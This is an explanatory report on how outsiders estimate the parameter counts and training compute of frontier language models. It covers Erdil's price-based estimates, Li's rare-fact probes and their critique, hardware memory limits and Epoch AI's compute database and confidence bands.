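| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

High speed and a low price both suggest a small model, because the chips have fewer parameters to fetch for each token. Chips can generate tokens for many users with a single fetch, which makes each token cheaper but makes each user wait longer for the next one. On a given chip, every model therefore has a minimum cost per token at each speed, and this minimum is lower for smaller models.

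Erdil plotted these lowest costs for GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it, using an internal Epoch AI model of inference costs. He assumed that OpenAI used Nvidia H200 chips and that an hour on each was worth $3. To break even at $10 per million tokens, each chip has to generate 300,000 tokens an hour, or about 83 per second across all its users, and more if OpenAI makes a profit. Erdil didn't know the profit margin, but he judged that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters. He warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two, which gives a range of 100 billion to 400 billion.

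His case for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was weaker. He thought a very well optimised service might run even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price without losing money. He concluded that Sonnet was smaller partly because he assumed that Anthropic charged well above cost, and partly because Sonnet slowed down little when handling 100,000 tokens of text. He called his figure of 400 billion parameters a guess.

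Outsiders can't see most of what determines speed and price, including the type of chip, the number of users sharing it and the precision with which a company stores the parameters. Erdil's calculation also assumes that GPT-4o was a scaled-down GPT-4 with the same proportions. If OpenAI made GPT-4o sparser than GPT-4, it could have more total parameters at a similar cost.

### Estimating size from rare facts

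General ability is a poor guide to a model's size, as the success of Llama 3.3 70B against GPT-4 shows. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) looked for an ability that developers can't improve without adding parameters, and chose the recall of obscure facts. Unlike the answer to a sum, the year that Hackergame, a hacking contest at Li's university, started (2014) can't be worked out, so a model has to store it in its parameters. Earlier experiments found that models can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual information per parameter.

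Li wrote a test of 1,400 questions, such as when a certain museum opened or which field a little-known computer scientist works in. He sorted them into seven tiers of 200, from easy to hard, using six reference models of increasing ability. A question went into the third tier, for example, if the third reference model could answer it and the second could not. The seventh tier held questions that none of the six could answer. In the first version of the study, a model gained a point for a correct answer, lost a point for a wrong one, and got zero for admitting that it didn't know. Its score was the average over the seven tiers.

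Li then fitted a line to the scores of 89 open-weight models, which had between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.147 · log₁₀(P) + 0.132,

where A is the score and P is the total parameter count in billions. To estimate the size of a closed model, he measured its score and solved for P. As a check, he left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.59, and 88 percent of the predictions were within a factor of three.

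For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters did, accounting for 79% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.79) against 51% for active parameters. This makes sense if facts are spread across all the experts, and it would give Li's method an advantage over estimates based on speed and price, which depend heavily on active parameters. The R² values overstate the difference, because the active counts in the sample lay close together, which lowers R². The typical prediction error was 1.49-fold with total parameters and 1.69-fold with active ones.

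The best closed models scored higher than the open ones, so Li had to extend the line past his data. In that range, lowering a model's score from 72 percent to 67.6 percent halves his formula's estimate, from 10 trillion parameters to 5 trillion. He estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval from 3.2 trillion to 29 trillion. His estimate for GPT-4o was 720 billion, more than three times Erdil's.

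Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found two serious faults, one of them in the scoring. Li had written that a model's score in a tier could fall below zero, but his code raised every negative score to zero. This helped small models most, because they more often guess wrongly instead of answering that they don't know, and so it flattened the line relating score to size. Removing the floor raises the score gain for a tenfold increase in size from 14.7 to about 28 percentage points, so a closed model's lead over the open ones implies far fewer extra parameters.

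Some of the questions were also flawed. Sturb and LawrenceC flagged 131 of the 1,400, mainly hard ones, as ambiguous or wrong. Of the 345 questions about researchers, 86 used a name that at least two researchers shared. Another question, about the highest peak in Bangladesh, had an outdated answer.

Correcting both faults reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC had little confidence in the new estimate either, and presented the size of the change as evidence that the method was unreliable.

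It isn't clear that their version is more accurate. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion parameters. The estimate was 3.1 trillion from Li's original line and 680 billion from the corrected one. Removing the floor worsened the line's fit to the open models, lowering R² from 0.917 to 0.815. But a good fit doesn't show that the estimates are right. With a milder penalty for wrong answers, Sturb and LawrenceC obtained an R² of 0.925, higher than Li's, yet the resulting sizes for closed models seemed too low to them.

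In a reply to their post, Li accepted the criticism and said he had produced the paper in about four days with AI agents. When he recalculated the sizes under different scoring rules and with different sets of open models, his estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters. He wrote that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models."

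Li later revised the paper, removing 89 questions and the penalty for wrong answers. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 trillion to 15 trillion. But without the penalty, a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that answers wrongly. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude models fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6 to 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li doesn't believe the models shrank, and he treats the later estimates as lower bounds because the later models refuse more often.

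GPT-4 scored 68.6 percent in the revised version, almost the same as GPT-5.1, which Li put at 634 billion parameters, about a third of GPT-4's leaked size. GPT-4o scored 65.4 percent, which corresponds to roughly 390 billion parameters. This is within Erdil's range, but it would make GPT-4o about 60 percent of the size implied by GPT-4's score, instead of an eighth of GPT-4's size. GPT-4 may have trained on less text than newer models and so not filled its capacity for facts, or the leaked figure may be too high. The size estimates could be off by about threefold in either direction, so we can't use them to tell which explanation is right or how steeply model size fell after GPT-4.

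One of Li's findings did hold up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC ran. Among open models of the same size, those from 2026 recall no more rare facts than those from 2023. By contrast, Li found that models of a given size improved by about 2 percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a reasoning test made up of difficult science questions. Recall of facts is therefore a much better basis for estimating size than general ability. More open models at the top of the range would improve the method most, since Li had only two reference points at a trillion parameters or more.

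### The memory limit

Hardware is another kind of evidence, because the chips that serve a model must hold all its parameters. Manufacturers link chips into groups that exchange data quickly. In 2023 a typical group was a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips and 640 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's later GB200 racks have about 13.8 terabytes, more than twenty times as much. A company can divide a model's layers among several groups, but each token must then pass through the groups in sequence, which slows the model down.

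Suppose a company stores each parameter in four bits, or half a byte, and fills half of each group's memory with parameters. The other half holds the intermediate results that the model keeps for each user's text. Each group can then hold at most about one parameter per byte of its total memory.

Let t be the time that the chips need to read their whole memory once, and k the number of groups. Reading the parameters takes t/2 in each group, or k · t/2 altogether. The groups work on different users' texts at the same time, so each one reads only 1/k of its stored results during any one step. Over k groups, that adds another t/2. One pass through the model therefore takes at least

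(k + 1) · t/2.

Suppose the company wants to serve each user 80 tokens per second. With speculative decoding, in which the system drafts several tokens with little compute and the model checks them together, a pass might yield three tokens. Each pass can then take at most 37.5 milliseconds, which limits k.

| Hardware | Memory per group | Time to read it, t | Most groups, k | Largest total parameter count |
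| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 server | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 server | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 13.8 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 28 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 20.7 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 21 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 20.7 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |

The GB300 rack has more memory than the GB200 rack, but its limit is lower because its chips take longer to read their full memory. The newer Rubin chips read much faster, so a company can use four racks in a row.

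These limits depend on the chosen speed, so a company that accepts slower output can serve a larger model. It can also do so by spreading each layer's experts over many servers, as DeepSeek does. But the calculation ignores the time chips spend on arithmetic and on sending data to each other, so the practical limit for this arrangement is lower.

Even so, the table is consistent with the fall in size after GPT-4. H100 or H200 servers could not have run a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 80 tokens per second, but one with 200 billion to 400 billion would have fitted easily. Limited memory was therefore a reason for companies to keep their models small in 2024, in addition to overtraining and distillation. The large racks then removed most of this constraint.

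With those racks, training compute becomes the tighter constraint. Suppose a developer has 10²⁷ FLOP for a model with 8x sparsity and trains it on 120 tokens per active parameter. From C = 6ND, the model would have about 1.2 trillion active parameters and 9.4 trillion in total, which fits in a single GB200 rack. Both the budget and the ratio are assumptions, so the calculation shows that a model of around 10 trillion parameters is practical to serve, but it doesn't show that any company has built one.

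### Model sizes in 2026

The most reliable parameter counts for 2026 come from open-weight models. The table compares three of them with earlier models from the same companies. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) and *Mistral Large 4* (2026) give the figures for Mistral's models. Chen's South China Morning Post report, *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*, and Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, give those for Moonshot's. Li lists the total parameter count for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

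| Company | Earlier model | 2026 model | Growth in total parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 3: 675 billion (41 billion active) | Mistral Large 4: 1.05 trillion (52 billion active) | 1.6x |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3: 671 billion (37 billion active) | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 1.6 trillion | 2.4x |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2: 1 trillion (32 billion active) | Kimi K3: 2.8 trillion (104 billion active) | 2.8x |

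Moonshot released Kimi K3's parameters in July 2026. It described the model as the first open one in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Its parameter count is more than one and a half times GPT-4's leaked total. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists it as using a four-bit number format, so its parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes. That is more than the memory of two H100 servers, but only about a tenth of a GB200 rack's.

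Active parameters have recovered much less. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion for each token, fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion and about a quarter of Llama 3.1 405B's. So whether models have returned to their old size depends on whether you count total or active parameters. The largest open models now store far more parameters than those of 2024 did, but they don't perform more arithmetic per token than the largest dense models.

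Outside estimates can also easily go wrong, as one did for Kimi K3. When Moonshot had offered the model to customers but not yet released its parameters, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave an estimate of 50 billion active parameters, less than half the true figure. The estimate probably came from multiplying the model's 2.8 trillion total parameters by 16/896, the fraction of routed experts used for each token, which gives exactly 50 billion. This calculation ignores the parameters outside the routed experts, most of which are used for every token. For DeepSeek-V3, the same calculation gives 21 billion instead of 37 billion. The total and the number of experts were public for both models, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclose less than that.

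Price has also become harder to interpret. Mistral AI charges $2.10 per million output tokens for Mistral Large 4, about a fifth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4o in late 2024. Yet Mistral Large 4 has about five times as many total parameters as Erdil estimated for GPT-4o. Anyone who applied Erdil's 2024 price comparison to Mistral Large 4 without allowing for newer chips and greater sparsity would conclude that it was very small.

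Published estimates for the leading closed models are too far apart to show how much the models have grown. The three main estimates for GPT-5.5 are 1.5 trillion, 4.7 trillion and 9.7 trillion parameters, and their intervals together run from 256 billion to 29 trillion. The leading closed models are probably larger now than Erdil estimated they were in 2024, since companies can now serve much larger models and open developers have already built them. The largest seem likely to have at least a trillion parameters in total, but it is much less certain that they are larger than GPT-4 was.

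### Erdil's forecasts

In the same December 2024 article, Erdil predicted that models would stop shrinking. The change from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's could happen only once, and he doubted that demand would jump again as quickly as it had after GPT-4. He also expected better hardware to favour larger models. He thought a large model would make better use of a generous inference budget than a small one, which is more likely to lose track of a long text or miss a complicated pattern.

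He expected the next generation of models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, in the first half of 2025, and gave about an 80 percent chance that most of them would have more parameters than GPT-4. Li's revised estimates are 2.0 trillion for GPT-5, 2.1 trillion for xAI's Grok 3, 3.0 trillion for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 847 billion for Claude Opus 4.1. Three of the four exceed GPT-4's leaked 1.8 trillion, but the intervals around all four include that figure. Sturb and LawrenceC's corrected figure for GPT-5 is 1.3 trillion, which is lower than GPT-4's. The forecast may well have been right, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

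Erdil also gave about a 60 percent chance that model sizes would grow less than tenfold over the following three years. He calculated that a company could already serve a model with around 100 trillion parameters, at about $3,000 per million output tokens and 10 to 20 tokens per second. But he thought using it would cost nearly as much as hiring a person for the same task. He expected most customers to get better results from a model with 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters that reasoned for longer.

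This forecast runs until about the middle of 2028. Between DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, the total size of large open models grew about fourfold in 19 months. At that rate, they would grow about fifteenfold in three years, more than Erdil thought likely. However, open models started well below GPT-4's reported size, so part of this growth may be catching up. For closed models, the estimates differ too much to show whether growth so far supports the forecast. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, total parameters more than doubled according to Li's revised figures, but rose by only about a tenth according to Sturb and LawrenceC's.

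## How do Epoch AI and other forecasters estimate training compute?

Companies that keep a model's size secret usually keep its training compute secret too, but outsiders can find more evidence about compute than about size. A large training run uses thousands of chips for months, and signs of those chips appear in cloud bills, press reports, power figures and satellite images. Epoch AI collects this evidence in a public database, and other forecasters often start from its figures.

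### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI's database contains 3,731 models, according to *Records*, the guide to its fields. An entry can include a model's parameter count, training compute, chips and length of training, with notes on where each figure came from. Epoch AI has a parameter count for 2,377 models but a training compute figure for only 1,429. It has the number of chips for 860 models and the length of training for 558.

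The database leaves out models that companies never reveal. It dates the others by their release because outsiders often don't know when training began. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, said in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* that the models companies were testing internally could be two or even four times the scale of those they had released.

Epoch AI's pages define a frontier model differently. *Records* defines it as a model among the top 5 by training compute at its release. *Overview*, which belongs to the same documentation, uses the top 10, as does *Training compute of frontier AI models*, an article with data up to May 2024. The difference has little effect on estimated trends, since Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the top 1 to the top 20 for the article and found that growth rates stayed fairly stable.

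Many of Epoch AI's forecasts use a broader category, "notable" models. Its *Inclusion* lists several ways to qualify, including more than 5,000 citations, a training cost of over $1 million, a million monthly users and a state-of-the-art result. About 1,100 models in the database qualify.

Sevilla described training compute as the best way his team had found to measure a model's scale, and scale as one of the best predictors of performance. The team chose compute even though the database has far more parameter counts than compute figures. Parameter counts would not show any of the increase in compute from Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B.

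### Counting operations and counting chips

If a developer reports its training compute, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise its staff prefer to count operations, which for a language model usually means applying the 6ND rule.

The parameter count should include only parameters used in arithmetic. Epoch AI gives the example of the original Transformer, a translation model from 2017 with 213 million parameters. It trained for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens, so the simple rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Adding up the operations layer by layer gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The difference comes mainly from 62 million parameters in the tables where the model looks up the list of numbers for each token, because a lookup involves no arithmetic. Those tables hold 29 percent of this model's parameters, but such tables hold a tiny share in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

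Epoch AI's second method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × training time in seconds.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent, because chips are idle part of the time while they wait for data from memory or from other chips. Developers seldom report utilisation, and the database has it for only 63 models, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can.

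OpenAI, for instance, disclosed that its image model ImageGPT took about 2,500 days of work by Nvidia V100 chips. Epoch AI assumed that the chips used 16-bit numbers, for which their peak speed is 125 trillion FLOP/s, and that utilisation was 30 percent. Multiplying by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives

2,500 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 86,400 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

With 50 percent utilisation, the answer would have been 1.35 × 10²².

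For Llama 2 70B, Meta published enough information to use both methods. Training took 1.72 million A100 chip-hours, and each A100 has a peak speed of about 312 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI assumed 40 percent utilisation and calculated 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting operations gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 9 percent more. The two estimates would match at 43.5 percent utilisation.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

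When a developer discloses neither the training tokens nor the hardware, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, its staff fit an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute is known. They then find the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model in question. Their final estimate is the median across all the benchmarks on which the model has been tested.

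This assumes that the unknown model turns compute into ability about as efficiently as the known ones. Newer models tend to be more efficient, so Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models that did at least as well for their compute as the Llama 3 family. Epoch AI tested the method by holding out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the rest. It reports that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. For Llama 3.1 405B, it gave 2.6 × 10²⁵, about a third too low.

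Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores also depend on how much compute they use when answering. It also made an exception for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. That model came out later than the others, so better algorithms would have made its training compute look larger than it was.

If someone infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, using that estimate as evidence that compute raises benchmark scores would be circular. Epoch AI tells researchers to exclude such estimates from studies of that relationship, and the database records which method produced each figure so that researchers can filter them out.

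The same circularity can mislead people who are asking whether scaling has stalled. Suppose a company trains a model with ten times the compute of its predecessor and the benchmark scores barely improve. Someone estimating compute from those scores would conclude that it had barely increased, and would think the company hadn't tried scaling when in fact it had tried and scaling had failed.

Different methods can produce very different estimates, as with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. In its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on benchmark scores. In a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, relying partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. At 40 percent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, that would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 ×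 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly two to nine times the benchmark-based estimate.

Where possible, Epoch AI combines methods. For Google's Gemini Ultra, it made one estimate from the number of chips Google probably had and another from the model's scores. Sevilla said the two were similar, which gave his team some confidence in a figure of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He added that the figure could still be off by a factor of five.

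### Confidence bands

Epoch AI labels its estimates with one of three levels of confidence, each of which stands for a 90 percent interval.

| Label | Interval | When it usually applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | ±3x | The developer reported the figure, or only a minor input such as utilisation is missing |
| Likely | ±10x | A more important detail is ambiguous, such as the number format |
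| Speculative | ±31x | The estimator had to choose plausible values for hardware and training time |

The label describes whichever is least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, and this is usually compute.

Epoch AI's guide to estimation gives GPT-4's training compute as an example of a speculative estimate. The central figure is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a factor of 31 either way gives a range from 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶. The low end is less than the compute used for Llama 2 70B, and the high end is more than that used for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run at about 5 × 10²⁶. The leaked details about GPT-4 would narrow the range a great deal if they are true.

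### GPT-4 worked both ways

In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published the report *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). The free part revealed only that the model was sparse and had more than a trillion parameters, but the subscriber-only part soon leaked. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, including 16 experts of about 111 billion each, and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. Each token went through two experts. HackerNoon's *The Next Era of AI* added that every token also used 55 billion shared parameters. That makes 277 billion active parameters per token, which HackerNoon rounded to 280 billion.

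Counting operations then gives

6 × 280 × 10⁹ × 13 × 10¹² = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The hardware figures come from *GPT-4 Tokens*, an anonymous copy of the leaked material. It lists about 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 percent utilisation. At full speed, these chips could together perform 7.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. These figures imply a total of between 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP (90 days at 32 percent) and 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP (100 days at 36 percent).

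| Basis | Inputs | Training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active parameters × tokens | 280 billion, 13 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips × time | 25,000 A100s, 90–100 days, 32–36% utilisation | 1.9–2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI's estimate | Hardware and training time | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Total parameters × tokens (a mistake) | 1.8 trillion, 13 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |

As with DeepSeek-V3, using total parameters overstates the compute, here by more than sixfold. The hardware figures show that this estimate is too high, because 25,000 A100s running at full speed for 100 days could have performed only 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the estimate.

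The first three results agree closely, but they are probably not independent. The leaked material also gives a total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 35 percent of what the chips could have done at full speed in 90 days, or 32 percent in 100 days, almost exactly the utilisation the leak reports. SemiAnalysis may therefore have counted operations first and calculated utilisation from the result. A year later, *100,000 H100 Clusters*, by SemiAnalysis analysts Patel and Nishball (2024), gave the same total and training time but only about 20,000 chips, which would require 40 to 44 percent utilisation. Epoch AI's estimate also relies on secondhand reporting about the hardware and training time, so a single error in the leak could affect all three results.

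The programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2023) in *A Really Big Computer*, gave a somewhat higher estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, based on 25,000 A100s running for about 90 days. At that figure, the chips would have run at about half their peak speed, which is the top of the typical range.

Hotz had described a different design in June 2023, with eight experts of 220 billion parameters each. The total of 1.76 trillion is nearly the same as in the SemiAnalysis report. But if each token had gone through two of those larger experts, about 440 billion parameters would have been active, and training on 13 trillion tokens would have taken 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. So knowing GPT-4's total parameter count would not be enough to determine its training compute.

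Errors in the GPT-4 estimate also affect estimates for other models. Inflection said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI recorded 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead, because the older Inflection-2 had used that much and the new model performed better.

### What the count leaves open

Estimators draw the boundary of training compute in different places.

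*Records* defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. But the guide to estimation puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column, which has a figure for only 260 models. The Decoder reported that GPT-4 was fine-tuned on about 2 trillion additional tokens in connection with its ability to process images. If those tokens went through all 280 billion active parameters, they would add 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 15 percent.

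Epoch AI also makes no adjustment for number formats. A chip can multiply 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones, but the results are less precise. Patel and Nishball put the peak speed of 100,000 H100s at 99 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 198 × 10¹⁸ with 8-bit numbers, and typical utilisation at 40 and 35 percent respectively. Over 100 days, the cluster would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations in the 16-bit format and 6.0 × 10²⁶ in the 8-bit one. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers therefore raises nominal training compute by 75 percent with the same chips and training time.

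In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", so forecasters must also decide whether to count the teacher's compute towards the student's. Epoch AI includes the compute of any pretrained model that becomes a component of the new one. A teacher isn't a component of its student, so this rule excludes its compute. Including it would make sense for measuring everything that went into the student, but a company that trained five students from one teacher would then have to divide the teacher's compute among them or count it five times.

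Outsiders may not know whether a model was distilled from another model. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training did not involve a larger or more expensive model, which contradicts Erdil's guess about distillation.

For language models, the 6ND rule also leaves out the compute used to generate training data. For AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, Epoch AI's database includes the operations used to simulate games, which made up most of the total. The two cases are similar, so it is hard to justify counting them differently, except on the grounds that AlphaGo Zero's games were part of its own training.

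### Estimates from money, power and chip sales

Sometimes the only clue to a model's training compute is a remark about cost. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it spent $30 million on H100s at $2.50 an hour, it would have bought 12 million chip-hours. At 40 percent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, the chips would perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. Epoch AI allowed for a wider range of costs and conditions and estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶.

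If even the cost of a model is secret, forecasters can estimate how much compute its developer has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents such estimates for five developers. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed on 8-bit operations with an H100's.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
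| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported because the company disclosed that its chips drew 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate the number of chips from their power use. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold around that time, allowing for an installation delay. It then divides the added power by the power each type of chip needs, including its share of the power for the server and other equipment.

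The amount of compute a gigawatt can power depends heavily on the mix of chips. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, so a gigawatt runs about 690,000 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so a gigawatt of GB200s provides as much compute as 1.2 million H100s.

As a check, Epoch AI also converted OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing into chips, using rental prices. For the end of 2025 this gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. For the end of 2024 the two methods gave 506,000 and 384,000. Epoch AI relies on the power figures because they need fewer assumptions.

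The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Its estimated capacity of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. This is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or used cheaper chips.

A developer's total capacity sets an upper limit on its largest training run but doesn't show how big the run was. If OpenAI had used its entire December 2025 fleet for 100 days at 40 percent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, it could have performed about 6 × 10²⁷ operations. But about half of its compute in 2025 went to serving users. Much of the rest probably went to experiments, since Epoch AI found that these took more of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 than final training runs did.

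Chip supply can also limit the size of any company's future training runs. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* started with the number of chips manufacturers could produce, then allowed for competition between developers and for chips that would be running models for users. It estimated that 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents could be available for training, enough for a run of between 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The range is wide partly because the forecast depended on factories that companies had not yet built.

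### How other forecasters use compute

Some forecasters predict how many models will cross a compute threshold. Crossing one can have legal consequences, since the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. In 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above that level and mentioned 22 more that it could not rule out.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projected the largest training run of each year from spending on hardware, computing speed per dollar and length of training. It then used the past distribution of compute to estimate how many smaller models would accompany that run. It forecast about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Versions built on the same training run count once, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model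 DeepSeek-R1 count as one model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) made a similar forecast up to 2028, but it also used Epoch AI's data on notable models, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that the underlying compute estimates are right.

In her 2020 report on biological anchors, written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated training compute to forecast when someone could afford to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. In several of her scenarios, she guessed how large such a model would be from the amount of computation the human brain performs per second. She then estimated how much training data a model of that size would need, and from this its training compute.

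Parameter count was therefore an intermediate step in Cotra's calculation, and the result also depended on how training data should grow with model size. She assumed that data would grow roughly as N^0.8, so a model a thousand times larger would need about 250 times as much. Chinchilla's rule, published two years later, calls for a thousand times as much data, which makes the training compute about four times higher. Her other assumptions affected the result far more, especially how long a model must act before it can learn whether it did well, which ranged from seconds to years.

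Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote a scenario in 2021 in which the largest model of 2024 took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Filan noted in his interview with Sevilla that this matched Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra, the largest model Epoch then knew of. It was a good guess, but Sevilla gave the Gemini Ultra estimate a fivefold margin of error, so the exact match was partly luck.

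The AI Futures Project's compute forecast, published in 2025 with its *AI 2027* scenario, begins with the world's supply of chips. It projects how many H100-equivalents will exist, what share the leading company will have, and how that company will divide them between training, experiments and running models. This approach doesn't require a guess about parameter count. In the forecast, a company's research can also speed up even if its largest training run stays the same size, because the company can use additional chips for experiments.

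On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, people predict how much compute the largest training run will use by a given date. If the developer hasn't disclosed that figure, whoever resolves the question has to use an estimate. Suppose the question is whether any run will pass 10²⁷ FLOP, and the best estimate for the largest one is 7 × 10²⁶. Even with Epoch AI's narrowest confidence band, the true figure could be from 2.3 × 10²⁶ to 2.1 × 10²⁷, so a forecaster who correctly predicted that a run would pass 10²⁷ could be scored as wrong.

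## Did training compute keep rising while model size did not?

Training compute rose quickly until at least the middle of 2025, and much faster than model size. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020 (90 percent interval 4x to 6x). At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, and it has increased roughly ten-thousandfold in all. Epoch AI also found that training compute for AI models of all kinds had grown 4.4x a year since 2010, long before ChatGPT.

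Much less evidence is available after mid-2025. The largest training run with a published estimate is still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Even before then, the companies with the best models often used far less compute than expected from the trend.

### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

A developer can increase training compute by using faster chips, more chips or longer training runs. Epoch AI measured how much each contributed to the growth in training compute among frontier models of all kinds since 2018.

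| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of total growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster chips | 1.41x | 1.36x–1.48x | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69x | 1.50x–1.91x | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x | 33% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6x a year, less than the 4.17x that Epoch AI measured directly for the same period. The gap arises because the database doesn't have all three figures for every model. For models with complete records, the product is 4.27x. Developers may also have learned to keep their chips busier, but Epoch AI left this out because it had utilisation figures for only 22 models.

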